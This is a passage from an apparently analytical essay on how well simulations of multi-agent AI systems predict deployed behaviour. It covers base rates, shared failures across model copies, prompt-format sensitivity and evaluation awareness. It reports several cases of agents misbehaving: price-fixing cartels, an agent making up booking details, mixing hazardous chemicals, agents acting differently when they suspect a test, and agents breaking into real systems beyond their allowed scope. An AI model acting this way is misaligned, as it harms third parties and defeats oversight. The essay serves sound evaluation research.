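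Some data exist on how long deployed agents work and how often humans are involved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, though that cutoff had nearly doubled in three months. Most turns were very unlike a 12-hour project without a human. Anthropic also used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), and simulations of risk usually resemble the complex tasks. Claude had no data on whether customers reviewed the work later.

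A deployed agent has an owner who can lose money or be sued. Staufer and colleagues mention that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Such an owner may rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. Agents in most simulations have no owners, so behavior that would soon provoke a complaint in deployment can continue until the run ends.

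Even with the right agents, the rules of the environment can determine the result. Li and Tao point out that the same population may behave very differently under another moderation policy, recommendation algorithm or pricing mechanism. They are discussing simulated people, but the point applies equally to a marketplace of AI agents.

### Real subjects in a laboratory

Economists have long studied real people in artificial circumstances, so they have already had much of this argument. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that laboratory games exaggerate how generous people are. They represent the value that a person gets from a choice as

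U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the choice, v is the money at stake, n is the strength of social norms and laws against the choice, and s is how closely others are watching. W is the value of the money gained, and M is the moral cost or benefit. Experimenters watch their subjects closely and usually offer small sums, so Levitt and List expect morality to affect choices more in the laboratory than in a market.

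Their best example shows that an experiment can use the right subjects and still not reproduce how they normally behave. List brought experienced sports-card dealers into a laboratory, where they gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't require it. He then sent undercover buyers to the same dealers at a card show. When a buyer was unlikely to return or could not have the card's quality checked, paying more hardly affected the quality. Dealers provided high quality only when their reputation was at stake.

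Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested this more systematically. Their participants played seven games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund. On another day, as each participant left the laboratory, the researchers staged one of five situations in which that person could give money or help someone. Behavior in the games did not explain what people did in these situations or how often they said they had helped others in the past. Earlier studies had produced mixed results, and the researchers suspect that journals had favored the positive ones.

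Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, reply that most experimenters only want to know the direction of an effect. They use a framework in which an outcome Y depends on all its causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

An experimenter changes X₁ and keeps everything else fixed. The size of the effect on Y carries over only if it doesn't depend on the other causes and each additional unit of X₁ has the same effect as the last. The direction carries over under much weaker conditions, namely that more X₁ always pushes Y the same way and the other causes don't reverse this. In Anthropic's coding experiment, for instance, the share of changes that agents merged fell as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models. Someone might reasonably expect larger groups of other agents to have more trouble too, but not the same percentages.

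Even the size of an effect sometimes carries over from laboratories to real workplaces. Estimates of how much a productive co-worker speeds up others, for example, are similar in both. But Al-Ubaydli and List conclude in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that researchers cannot say much in general until they run more field experiments that link the two settings.

Researchers who study AI agents can copy a deployed agent's input much more completely than an economist can recreate a dealer's day at a card show. But they lack a theory like Levitt and List's to help predict which way an artificial setting distorts behavior, so they can't assume that deployed agents will behave worse than simulated ones, or better. Reid and colleagues recommend treating language models as black boxes.

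### The deployed rate as a weighted sum

Suppose we want to know how often deployed groups of agents destroy one another's work. Call this rate R. If we divide deployments into conditions c that don't overlap and together cover every case, then

R = Σ p(c) × r(c)

where p(c) is the share of deployments in condition c, and r(c) is how often the outcome occurs under that condition. A simulation estimates r(c) for the few conditions that the researchers set up. It provides no information about p(c), because they chose those conditions themselves.

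In a hypothetical simulation, agents with contradictory orders destroy each other's work in 60% of runs, and agents with compatible orders do so in 0.5%. If 1% of deployed groups have contradictory orders, the deployed rate R is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%. If 10% do, R is about 6.5%, roughly six times as high, though the simulation results are the same. The 60% figure can be accurate for groups with contradictory orders and still be a very poor estimate of R, which also depends on how common those groups are.

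The formula also shows that testing only some conditions can leave R very uncertain. Suppose researchers have tested the conditions found in a share q of all deployments, and the outcome occurs in a share r of those deployments. R must then lie between qr and qr + (1 − q), because the outcome could occur in none of the remaining deployments or in all of them. If q is 30% and r is 10%, R could be anything from 3% to 73%. To narrow the range, researchers have to test conditions that cover more deployments or find good reasons to think that the untested conditions are similar to the tested ones.

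Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. This is a sensible precaution for a company that has simulated its own planned system, since it knows roughly which conditions to expect. It works less well for deployed agents in general. A factor of three turns 60% into an impossible 180%, even though the true rate might be 1%. And if a failure never occurred in the simulation, the estimate stays zero whatever the factor. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately provoking rare failures.

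Data from real use can supply part of p. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in its sample, but that share could differ if one counted agents instead of calls. If one agent makes 1,000 calls and nine others make ten each, the busy agent is 10% of the agents but makes 92% of the calls. Anthropic notes that its method therefore gives extra weight to long jobs, and that it sees only the use of its own models.

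Separate percentages also don't show how often conditions occur together. If half of all calls are for software and 73% involve a human, supervised software work could make up between 23% and 50% of calls. This matters because conditions can interact. Suppose a failure happens in 5% of runs, giving the agents a private chat raises the rate to 45%, and having a human approve every message lowers it from 5% to 2%. Adding the two changes would give an estimate of 42% with both in place. But if the approver stops the harmful messages, the real figure might still be 2%. Researchers can find out only by testing the combination. Nine conditions with two options each have 512 combinations, so running each combination 30 times would take 15,360 runs.

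The formula also treats p and r as fixed, but companies respond to what their agents do. They may add human approval after an expensive failure, which changes p. Attackers may look for the conditions under which agents fail and create them on purpose. Levitt and List compare their argument to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another because people adapt. A simulated failure rate could become outdated because people used the result to fix the problem.

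Agents also create conditions for one another during a run. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The jammed queue developed during the run and was not a starting condition. Researchers can keep the formula if c describes only how a deployment starts and r includes everything that follows. But they then have to simulate the whole period they care about, because a short run might end before the queue jams.

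### When copies make the same choice

The mix of agents is a good test of whether simulated agents are models or samples of deployed ones, because simulated populations are often much more uniform. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 gave their branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

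Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, scaffold and context, so copies that share all three behave alike. It expects more variety in the real world, where agents have different histories and do not all run on Claude, but still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more similarly than people would.

That comparison with people is still a prediction. Anthropic doesn't report giving the same task to a group of programmers, and some programmers might have chosen the same name too, since "MVP" (minimum viable product) and "game loop" are standard terms. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that measured uniformity depends on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent agents, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. Some estimates almost vanish when these choices change. Eighteen matching names out of 30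 is far more than random word choice would produce, but that is a poor baseline because programmers don't choose names at random.

Uniformity among agents can be dangerous even when it doesn't change their average error rate. Suppose ten agents check a payment, and each misses a certain kind of fraud 10% of the time. All ten miss it once in ten billion cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten cases if they always make the same errors. Either way, an average of one agent in ten misses it, so a researcher who tests one agent, or reports only the average, can't tell the two systems apart.

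Deployed systems may well share such weaknesses. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they documented relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, although nine let users choose between providers. Reid and colleagues note that organizations normally use one model throughout because maintaining several costs more. A company that starts 30 agents from one template on the same project recreates the conditions of Anthropic's experiment almost exactly.

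Mixing models helps less than one might hope, because different models can still fail in the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of the old engineering idea of having several programmers write the same program separately in the hope that their mistakes will differ. The test used different coding agents and three programming languages. Even so, 81 pairs of programs in different languages failed in exactly the same cases, though many other pairs failed in different ones.

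Agents can also become more alike by talking to one another. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that interacting agents developed correlated errors and converging preferences, and that the remedies tested did not solve the problem. Researchers can separate this effect from that of a shared model by running the same agents with and without communication. If the agents agree without communicating, their shared model or instructions are the likelier cause. In the branch-name case, all the agents started at once, so they had little chance to copy one another.

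Uniformity among simulated agents is an artefact if the deployed agents won't share its cause. Researchers can investigate this by varying the simulated agents' histories, starting times and models, one at a time. I expect the matching branch names to disappear fairly easily, since an agent that had already worked on the project for a week would probably choose another name. The jammed queue is more likely to persist, because when a service slows down, every agent that depends on it faces the same problem at once and can gain by sending requests more often, whatever model it runs on. Even then, the result would hold only for services that don't limit how often each user can send requests.

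## Do the results survive changes that should not matter?

Choices that seem too trivial to mention, such as whether researchers describe an agent in a sentence or in bullet points, can change a simulation's result as much as obvious differences between simulation and deployment, such as a new model version or a human approver. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The copies cooperated 98% of the time when a short paragraph told each to maximize its long-term payoff and look for patterns it could exploit, but only 23% of the time when a bulleted list gave practically the same instructions.

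### How a small difference grows

Almost any edit to a prompt changes the probabilities of a language model's possible answers at least slightly, and sometimes the change is large, even for a model working alone. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that accuracy can shift by 30 percentage points when researchers change only the character that separates the examples in a prompt.

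If a model answers a single question, the effect of the edit ends with the answer. In a simulated society, other agents read that answer and respond to it, and the first agent then reads their responses. Suppose that two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that each has a probability ε of defecting in any round while cooperation lasts, and that after the first defection both defect until the end. Over T rounds, each agent's average rate of cooperation is

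C = (1 − ε) × (1 − q^T) / (T × (1 − q)), where q = (1 − ε)²

Here q is the chance that both agents cooperate in a given round if nobody has defected yet. In a ten-round game, C is about 91% when ε is 1% and about 42% when ε is 10%. An edit that raises ε from 1% to 10% therefore lowers cooperation by 9 percentage points in the first round but by 49 over the whole game.

Interaction can also dampen a disturbance. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) repeatedly added unrelated passages to the prompts of agents that talked for 200 rounds. The passages diverted the conversations for a while but did not make them more varied in the long run. The experiment had only three runs.

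In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents debate a policy question for 20 rounds and choose among three options. To separate the growth of small differences from ordinary randomness, they removed all randomness from the software, so repeated runs were identical. They then wrote 19 variants of each scenario, ten with different phrasing and nine with different formatting, and kept the facts and options the same. Committees given different variants moved apart in their preferences as the debate went on, and often ended with different recommendations. These changes often had less effect when the agents judged the variants without a debate, which suggests that the debate tended to add to a sensitivity that was already there.

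Commercial models gave unstable results even when nobody changed the prompt. Shimao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, and the committees still diverged from one run to the next. They estimated a growth rate λ, where the distance between runs grows by a factor of about e^(λt) over t rounds. In one scenario, λ was 0.022 for five copies of the same model and 0.095 for a mixture of models. Between the third round and the twentieth, the distance would grow about 1.5 times at the lower rate and 5 times at the higher one. The runs diverged more slowly in all four scenarios where the researchers cut the number of earlier arguments that agents could see from 15 to 3, so small differences probably grow partly because agents keep rereading and answering old arguments.

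### Representation changes and design changes

A representation change gives agents the same information in another form, for example by listing the options in a different order or showing past moves as a table instead of a story. A design change alters what agents are told or the setting, for example by changing their goals, the length of their memory or the size of the group.

If a representation change alters the result, the result is at least partly an artefact, because the change gives agents no reason to act differently. A design change, however, may be a real cause of a different result. If agents stop cooperating because a researcher told them to be selfish, for example, the researcher should report that cooperation depends on those instructions.

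Changes of representation can be hard to tell from changes of design. In some runs, Ye and colleagues described defecting as exploiting the other player. They classed this as a representation change because the payoffs stayed the same. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, classed a similar change as a design change because it adds a moral judgment. Bin Tareaf's classification seems better, since a person might also take the word "exploit" as a hint about how to behave.

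### Bullet points in four models

Ye and colleagues first reported the effect of bullet points in May 2026, in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They ran each condition 30 times with each of four models. The difference between prose and bullets was 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Their paper from October matched the runs in pairs and corrected the statistical tests for the number of comparisons, which the first had not done. The differences remained almost the same, and the new paper also gives figures for a persona laid out as a table:

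| Model | Bullets instead of prose | Table instead of prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 points | −1 point |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 points | −14 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 points | −36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 point | −8 points |

The three personas also differ slightly in wording. The paragraph mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence, while the list and the table put "Stay strategic and competitive" on its own line. This extra emphasis could explain why Gemini cooperated less when given either one. It can't explain the result for GPT-5.2, which cooperated about 97% of the time when given the table. Other changes had smaller effects on GPT-5.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised its cooperation by 19 points, and changing how it saw the history of the game changed its cooperation by at most 6 points.

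Each model also played against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one copied its opponent's last move. For GPT-5.2, replacing prose with bullets changed cooperation by 27 points on average against the programs and by 75 points when it played a copy of itself. Replacing prose with a table changed cooperation by 59 points against the programs but by only 1 point against a copy, so a researcher who tested only pairs of copies would have concluded that the table had almost no effect.

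In the May results, GPT-5.2 played against the program that always cooperated and earned 2.00 points more per round when given the table than when given the paragraph. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in almost every round when given the paragraph and defected in almost every round when given the table. Yet two copies that were both given the table cooperated with each other.

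Ye and colleagues attribute the differences between these two settings to interaction, but their comparison mixes the effect of interaction with the effect of what the agents believed about their opponents. Agents facing a program were told that it followed a fixed policy, while agents facing a copy were told that it was another model with the same kind of prompt. An agent might cooperate with its copy because it expects the copy to make the same choice, which is no reason to cooperate with a fixed program.

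### Who replies to whom

The second experiment was a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation could post, repost, reply or do nothing for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents formed echo chambers by mostly responding to others on their own side. One of their measures was assortativity,

r = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of interactions between agents with the same opinion, and e is the share expected if opinions made no difference. If e is 40% and o is 55%, r is 0.25. If agents respond only to their own side, r is 1.

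When the researchers rewrote bulleted personas as prose, r fell by 0.19 for GPT-5.2. The agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, so they replied and reposted about as often as before but picked different people. In the May experiments, r rose from 0.14 to 0.29 when the researchers started with a network that connected more like-minded agents. The layout of the personas therefore had a somewhat larger effect than who was connected to whom, which is one of the main things such a simulation is meant to study. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the layout made almost no difference to r.

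The starting network is a design choice, and its effect is a reasonable finding about when echo chambers form. In the least segregated network, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 54% in the other two.

Some of the results about design changes differed between May and October. In the May experiments with GPT-5.2, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chambers, and making agents active more often had no detectable effect. In October, the number of posts had no detectable effect, and more activity strengthened the echo chambers. The May result for the number of posts may have been a chance difference, since the tests were uncorrected, and the unpaired runs may have been too noisy to detect a real effect of activity. One robustness study with 30 runs per condition isn't enough to settle which design choices matter.

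### Twelve models and five kinds of game

Ye and colleagues compared agents only with other agents. Bin Tareaf built SILICA, a set of simulations that also compares agents with people, and did 9,115 runs with 12 openly downloadable models. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, contributing to a common pool, bargaining, a number-guessing contest, and agreeing on a shared name. Each game has a published result from human players, which Bin Tareaf calls an anchor.

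A small or noisy experiment can easily miss even a large difference between agents and people. To check whether they match, Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests. Each outcome had a margin set in advance, and a model passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from people lay inside that margin. For example, people put about 50% of their points into the common pool at first, and the margin was 10 percentage points. An interval of 3 to 9 percentage points above the human figure would pass, but an interval of 3 to 12 would not.

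In the common-pool game, each of four players receives 20 points per round. Each point put in the pool pays every player 0.4 points, so the group gains by contributing, but a contributor gets back less than half of what they put in. People's contributions usually fall to about 15% by the tenth round. First-round contributions matched the human benchmark in eight of the 11 models with enough data, but final-round contributions matched in none. Seven models contributed more in the final round than in the first, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. A traditional agent-based model came much closer to the human pattern. Its players followed a written rule that based their contributions on what others gave, and their average contribution fell from 48% to 7%.

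The first-round match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half is an obvious number to choose, and two of the eight models that passed contributed half in practically every run, while people vary. A simulation can also start like a human group but respond to a new rule in the opposite way. In the human experiment used for comparison, people contributed more when they could pay to punish one another. The same option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare.

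Bin Tareaf then changed one feature at a time. Representation changes significantly altered behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons, and design changes did so in 56 of 111. The models were therefore sensitive mostly to content, but some representation changes had large effects. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two moves lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. Among the design changes, a selfish persona eliminated cooperation in two models, as one might expect. An instruction to reason step by step lowered cooperation by 99 points in Qwen3-8B, which is harder to explain because the instruction contains no information about the game.

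Eight of the 71 comparisons showed an effect, but the tests could have missed moderate differences in the other 63 because most of the changed versions had only ten runs. On the other hand, Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same value, and including them would have made the models look steadier.

It's also unclear why persona format had large effects in three of Ye and colleagues' four models when representation changes rarely had a detectable effect in SILICA. The personas may partly explain the difference, because SILICA's standard persona was neutral, while Ye and colleagues asked for long-term success, which can favor cooperation, and for exploitation, which favors defection. Layout may matter more when an agent's instructions conflict in this way. Researchers could check this by giving the same models both studies' personas in every layout.

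### Following incentives or repeating a known result

The training data of language models probably includes many accounts of these classic games, so an agent may repeat a published result instead of responding to its situation. SILICA tests for this by changing the payoffs so that the published behavior no longer benefits the agent.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people tend to reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. A responder maximizing its own points should now reject anything below 40, while one repeating the human pattern should accept 33 or 37, so only offers between about 30 and 40 can distinguish the two. At first, each model played both roles, and seven of the nine models never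 made an offer in that range.

Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points and repeated each offer 20 times. This shows where each model switches from rejecting to accepting. The average rejection rate can't show this, because a responder that follows the payoffs can have the same average as one that rejects two offers in three at random. Six of the nine offers are below 40, so the responder that follows the payoffs rejects at least 67% of them.

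Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason before answering, switched at 40. Qwen3-14B moved in the right direction, from 25 to 33. Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37.

Bin Tareaf concludes that Qwen3-32B had memorized the human threshold. But the model showed no threshold in the standard game, where the human pattern should have been easiest to recall. Generosity could also explain its choices. If a rejection still leaves the proposer with nothing, a responder that accepts 37 gives up 3 points so that the proposer can have 63. The model's behavior in an altered prisoner's dilemma is better evidence that it was repeating a memorized pattern. Cooperating always earned more points in that version, and Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds. Yet it defected in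 32% of final rounds, which would make sense only in the ordinary game.

### Are newer models steadier?

Bin Tareaf ran every model on one consumer graphics card, which excluded the large commercial models that many companies deploy. Apart from the naming game, the games lasted either ten rounds or a single decision. Each change had only two runs in the single-decision games, too few for a statistical test. The human anchors come mostly from students in Western countries. Bin Tareaf did the study alone, and no independent analyst checked the code, although the complete records are public.

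Larger models may also be sensitive to prompt formatting. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than any model in SILICA, and bullet points still changed its behavior drastically. But GPT-5.2 is now several releases old, and models that reason at length before answering might be less affected by a prompt's layout.

The best evidence that results can survive such changes comes from exam questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three different prompts. GPT-5 answered 98.6% to 98.8% correctly, depending on the prompt, and Claude Opus 4 answered 97.8% to 98.0% correctly. Equivalence tests confirmed that any differences between prompts were within 2 percentage points for these two models. Shuffling the answer choices made no meaningful difference either.

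This is encouraging, but the questions have correct answers, and the models scored close to perfect. A model that can work out the right answer will probably reach it from any clear wording. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which has no such answer, a careful model could reason backward from the last round and defect, or cooperate for the higher joint score, and the wording could influence which it chose.

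SILICA is little help here because R1-Distill was its only reasoning model and completed only part of the tests. Ku also tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, apparently the same model, and could not show that its accuracy was equivalent across prompts. A model that follows incentives in one game may therefore not be steady in general. Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. Running one model with that mode on and off, under many wordings of the same game, would answer the question more directly.

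### Deployed agents also have a layout

The effect of bullet points is an error to remove if the agents stand in for people. But the prompts of deployed agents also have a format, often copied from a template, and if one company uses prose and another uses bullets, their agents may really behave differently. The finding that GPT-5.2 agents' cooperation depends on layout may therefore be true of agents in use, even though the claim that they cooperate 98% of the time is wrong as a general statement. This dependence would itself be a risk, because an employee tidying up a prompt could unintentionally make an approved agent much more aggressive, and an attacker could search for wordings that have this effect.

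Researchers still have to show that this fragility carries over to deployed agents. Deployed prompts can be much longer than the ones in these games, so the layout of four lines may matter less. Developers also revise prompts until their agents pass tests, which could remove the most fragile wordings, at least until a new model arrives. And deployed agents meet agents with different prompts, whereas Ye and colleagues gave both players the same persona format. Suppose half of all GPT-5.2 agents have the persona as a paragraph, half have it as bullets, and they meet at random. Then a quarter of pairs both have the paragraph, a quarter both have the bullets, and half are mixed. The experiment provides no figure for mixed pairs, so overall cooperation could be anywhere between 30% and 80%.

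More runs with the same prompt don't solve the problem. If a researcher tries W wordings with n runs each, the standard error of the average, a measure of how far it is likely to be from the true average, is

SE = √(σ_w² / W + σ_r² / (W × n))

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r is the standard deviation between runs with the same wording. Suppose these are 20 and 10 points. With one wording and 300 runs, the standard error is 20 points. With 30 wordings and ten runs each, it is less than 4 points, although the total number of runs is the same.

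The wordings should vary the layout, the order of options, the names of agents and the way the prompt presents past events. Researchers should choose them before seeing any results, but don't need to test every combination. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) varied seven features of a simulated social network at once, and drew the settings at random for most of their 595 runs. This let them estimate each feature's average effect, and check whether features changed one another's effects, without running all 1,024 possible combinations. The choice of model mattered most, although they tested only small models.

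Researchers can reasonably average results over representation changes, preferably weighting each format by how common it is in deployment. Averaging over models or design changes is less useful because, for example, an average of selfish and generous agents describes neither kind. Researchers should report those results separately unless they know how common each kind of agent is. To test whether private messages increase collusion, they should compare agents with and without private messages under every wording and check how often the difference has the same sign.

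Researchers should report how much the results vary between prompt wordings, as well as the average. If agents never collude under nine wordings and always collude under a tenth, the average is 10%, but a company using the tenth will see collusion every time. Since most companies keep their prompts private, outside researchers often can't tell how common such a wording is. A company can at least test its own prompt and the variations its employees are likely to make, and repeat the tests when it changes the model.

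## Do agents behave differently when they take the situation for a test?

Agents can react to what they think a simulation is for, as well as to what happens in it. An agent that suspects a test may do what it thinks the testers want. One that suspects nothing may still play a part that the scenario suggests, or reproduce accounts of similar experiments from its model's training data. These behaviors can produce similar transcripts, but each biases results differently, and researchers need different checks to detect them.

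### Describing an action and taking it

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, without letting it act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such tests lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts. For a safety test of this kind to have it, a model's answers would have to match what an agent running on that model does.

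This requires two assumptions. Scaffold-generalization means that the answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, and situation-generalization means that behavior carries over across the relevant real situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mostly attack scaffold-generalization, because answering and acting differ in four ways:

- **Input.** A questionnaire might state in a few sentences that the developer will replace the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself. A deployed agent would have to work this out from a screen full of lunch plans, emails and a fire safety policy.
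- **Output.** The model picks from a few ready-made answers, while an agent combines many small steps that may each look harmless.
- **Interaction.** An agent sees the result of each step and adjusts.
- **Processing.** The scaffold gives an agent memory and prompts it to plan.

Behavior would have to stay the same despite all four differences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think this is unlikely, but they call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

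In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models the same information in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Each of the 11 tasks combined an innocent instruction with a hidden hazard. In one, somebody asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Models chose the hazardous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, they pointed out the danger before acting.

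The whole increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. Chat answers were therefore a very poor guide to some models and a fair guide to others, and the answers alone didn't show which were which, since DeepSeek was as safe in chat as the OpenAI models.

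Simulated societies avoid part of this problem because their agents act and see the results. But a repeated prisoner's dilemma still resembles a questionnaire, since it gives agents a short description and two permitted answers per round. A shared programming project with real tools is much closer to deployment. Neither setting establishes that agents would behave the same way in deployment, because they may notice that the situation is artificial.

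### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is when a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. This may make agents look safer than they are. In SayDo, the model's visible reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 19% of hazardous episodes where it gave a single answer and 6% of those where it worked step by step. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Alt warns that simulations may therefore underestimate the danger.

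That comparison may exaggerate the effect of awareness. Models suspected a test more often in the single-answer settings, where they also acted unsafely less often. An obvious hazard might also prompt both suspicion and refusal, without one causing the other. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports a scan of 1,680 agent transcripts in which clear signs of awareness usually accompanied refusal or safe behavior, but this doesn't show that awareness caused the behavior either.

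Awareness of being tested can also make agents behave worse, depending on what they think the test is for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents in the reproduction most often thought they were being tested on whether they would invent data when a task was impossible. The next most common guess was a test of ability or creativity. One agent, running on the model GLM 5.2, guessed this, which encouraged it to try methods outside the permitted scope. The researchers doubt that awareness was the main cause of the behavior they saw. OpenAI's agents had also recognized a test environment during the real incident.

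Taking a situation for a test can affect an agent's behavior unpredictably. In one SayDo episode, DeepSeek concluded that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response. It then guessed that the evaluators wanted it to mix the chemicals, and mixed them.

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes found less awareness when they tested agents on ordinary office and customer-service work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 scenarios that each institute ran with three models and its own software. Reviewers read a tenth of the transcripts, then searched others for the unusual behavior they had found. Agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and only did so in a scenario about booking a flight. After a card error, one agent decided the website was a demo and looked for a test payment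 button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it decided to make up reservation details and add the flights to the user's calendar.

These tests paired one agent with a simulated user. Evidence from groups of agents is mostly anecdotal. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes simulated businesses in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels. According to NeuronFeed, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes another market in which Claude fixed the price of bottled water with a rival and apparently indicated that it knew the market was simulated. These remarks don't show that awareness of the simulation caused the collusion, and Fable 5's remark suggests that it thought the rule against price-fixing still applied. Researchers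 could learn more by varying how real the same market looks and comparing how often the agents collude.

### How much awareness matters

Suppose agents take their situation for a test or simulation in a share a of simulated runs and a share b of deployed ones. They misbehave in a share x of the runs in which they believe this and a share y of the others. If the belief has the same effect in both places, and nothing else differs, the simulated rate of misbehavior minus the deployed rate is

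(a − b)(x − y)

DeepSeek misbehaves 24% of the time when it suspects a simulation and 39% of the time when it doesn't. If simulated agents suspect a simulation 19% of the time and deployed agents never do, the simulation underestimates misbehavior by about 3 percentage points. If simulated agents actually suspect one 60% of the time but often don't say so, the error is 9 points. If deployed agents are just as suspicious as simulated ones, there is no error.

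It is difficult to estimate how often agents suspect a test. Searching transcripts for telltale words is easy, but in *Instrumental Choices* most matches for words such as "simulation" and "supervisor" referred to things in the task itself. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a more flexible method, in which GPT-5 read transcripts and judged whether the agent suspected an artificial situation. Alt tried two such classifiers from different model families, and their judgments agreed closely. However, these classifiers can judge only what the agent wrote, and some developers hide or summarize their models' reasoning.

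A better way to estimate the effect is to vary how real the situation looks and measure what the agents do. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) took an automated auditor, an AI system that sets up test situations for another model, and gave it system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The average score on their measure of how hard the audits were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

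This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of that kind. But the improved audits were still distinguishable from real use, and awareness of being tested may affect cheating on a programming task less than it affects, say, negotiating with a rival.

### When agents take the real world for a simulation

Researchers can't safely dismiss bad behavior in a simulation on the grounds that the agents knew nothing was at stake, unless agents can also tell when something is. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models either didn't recognize that the stakes were real or recognized it and carried on. The models were doing security exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

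Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model described the real internet as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 realized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 also treated outsiders' systems as part of the exercise.

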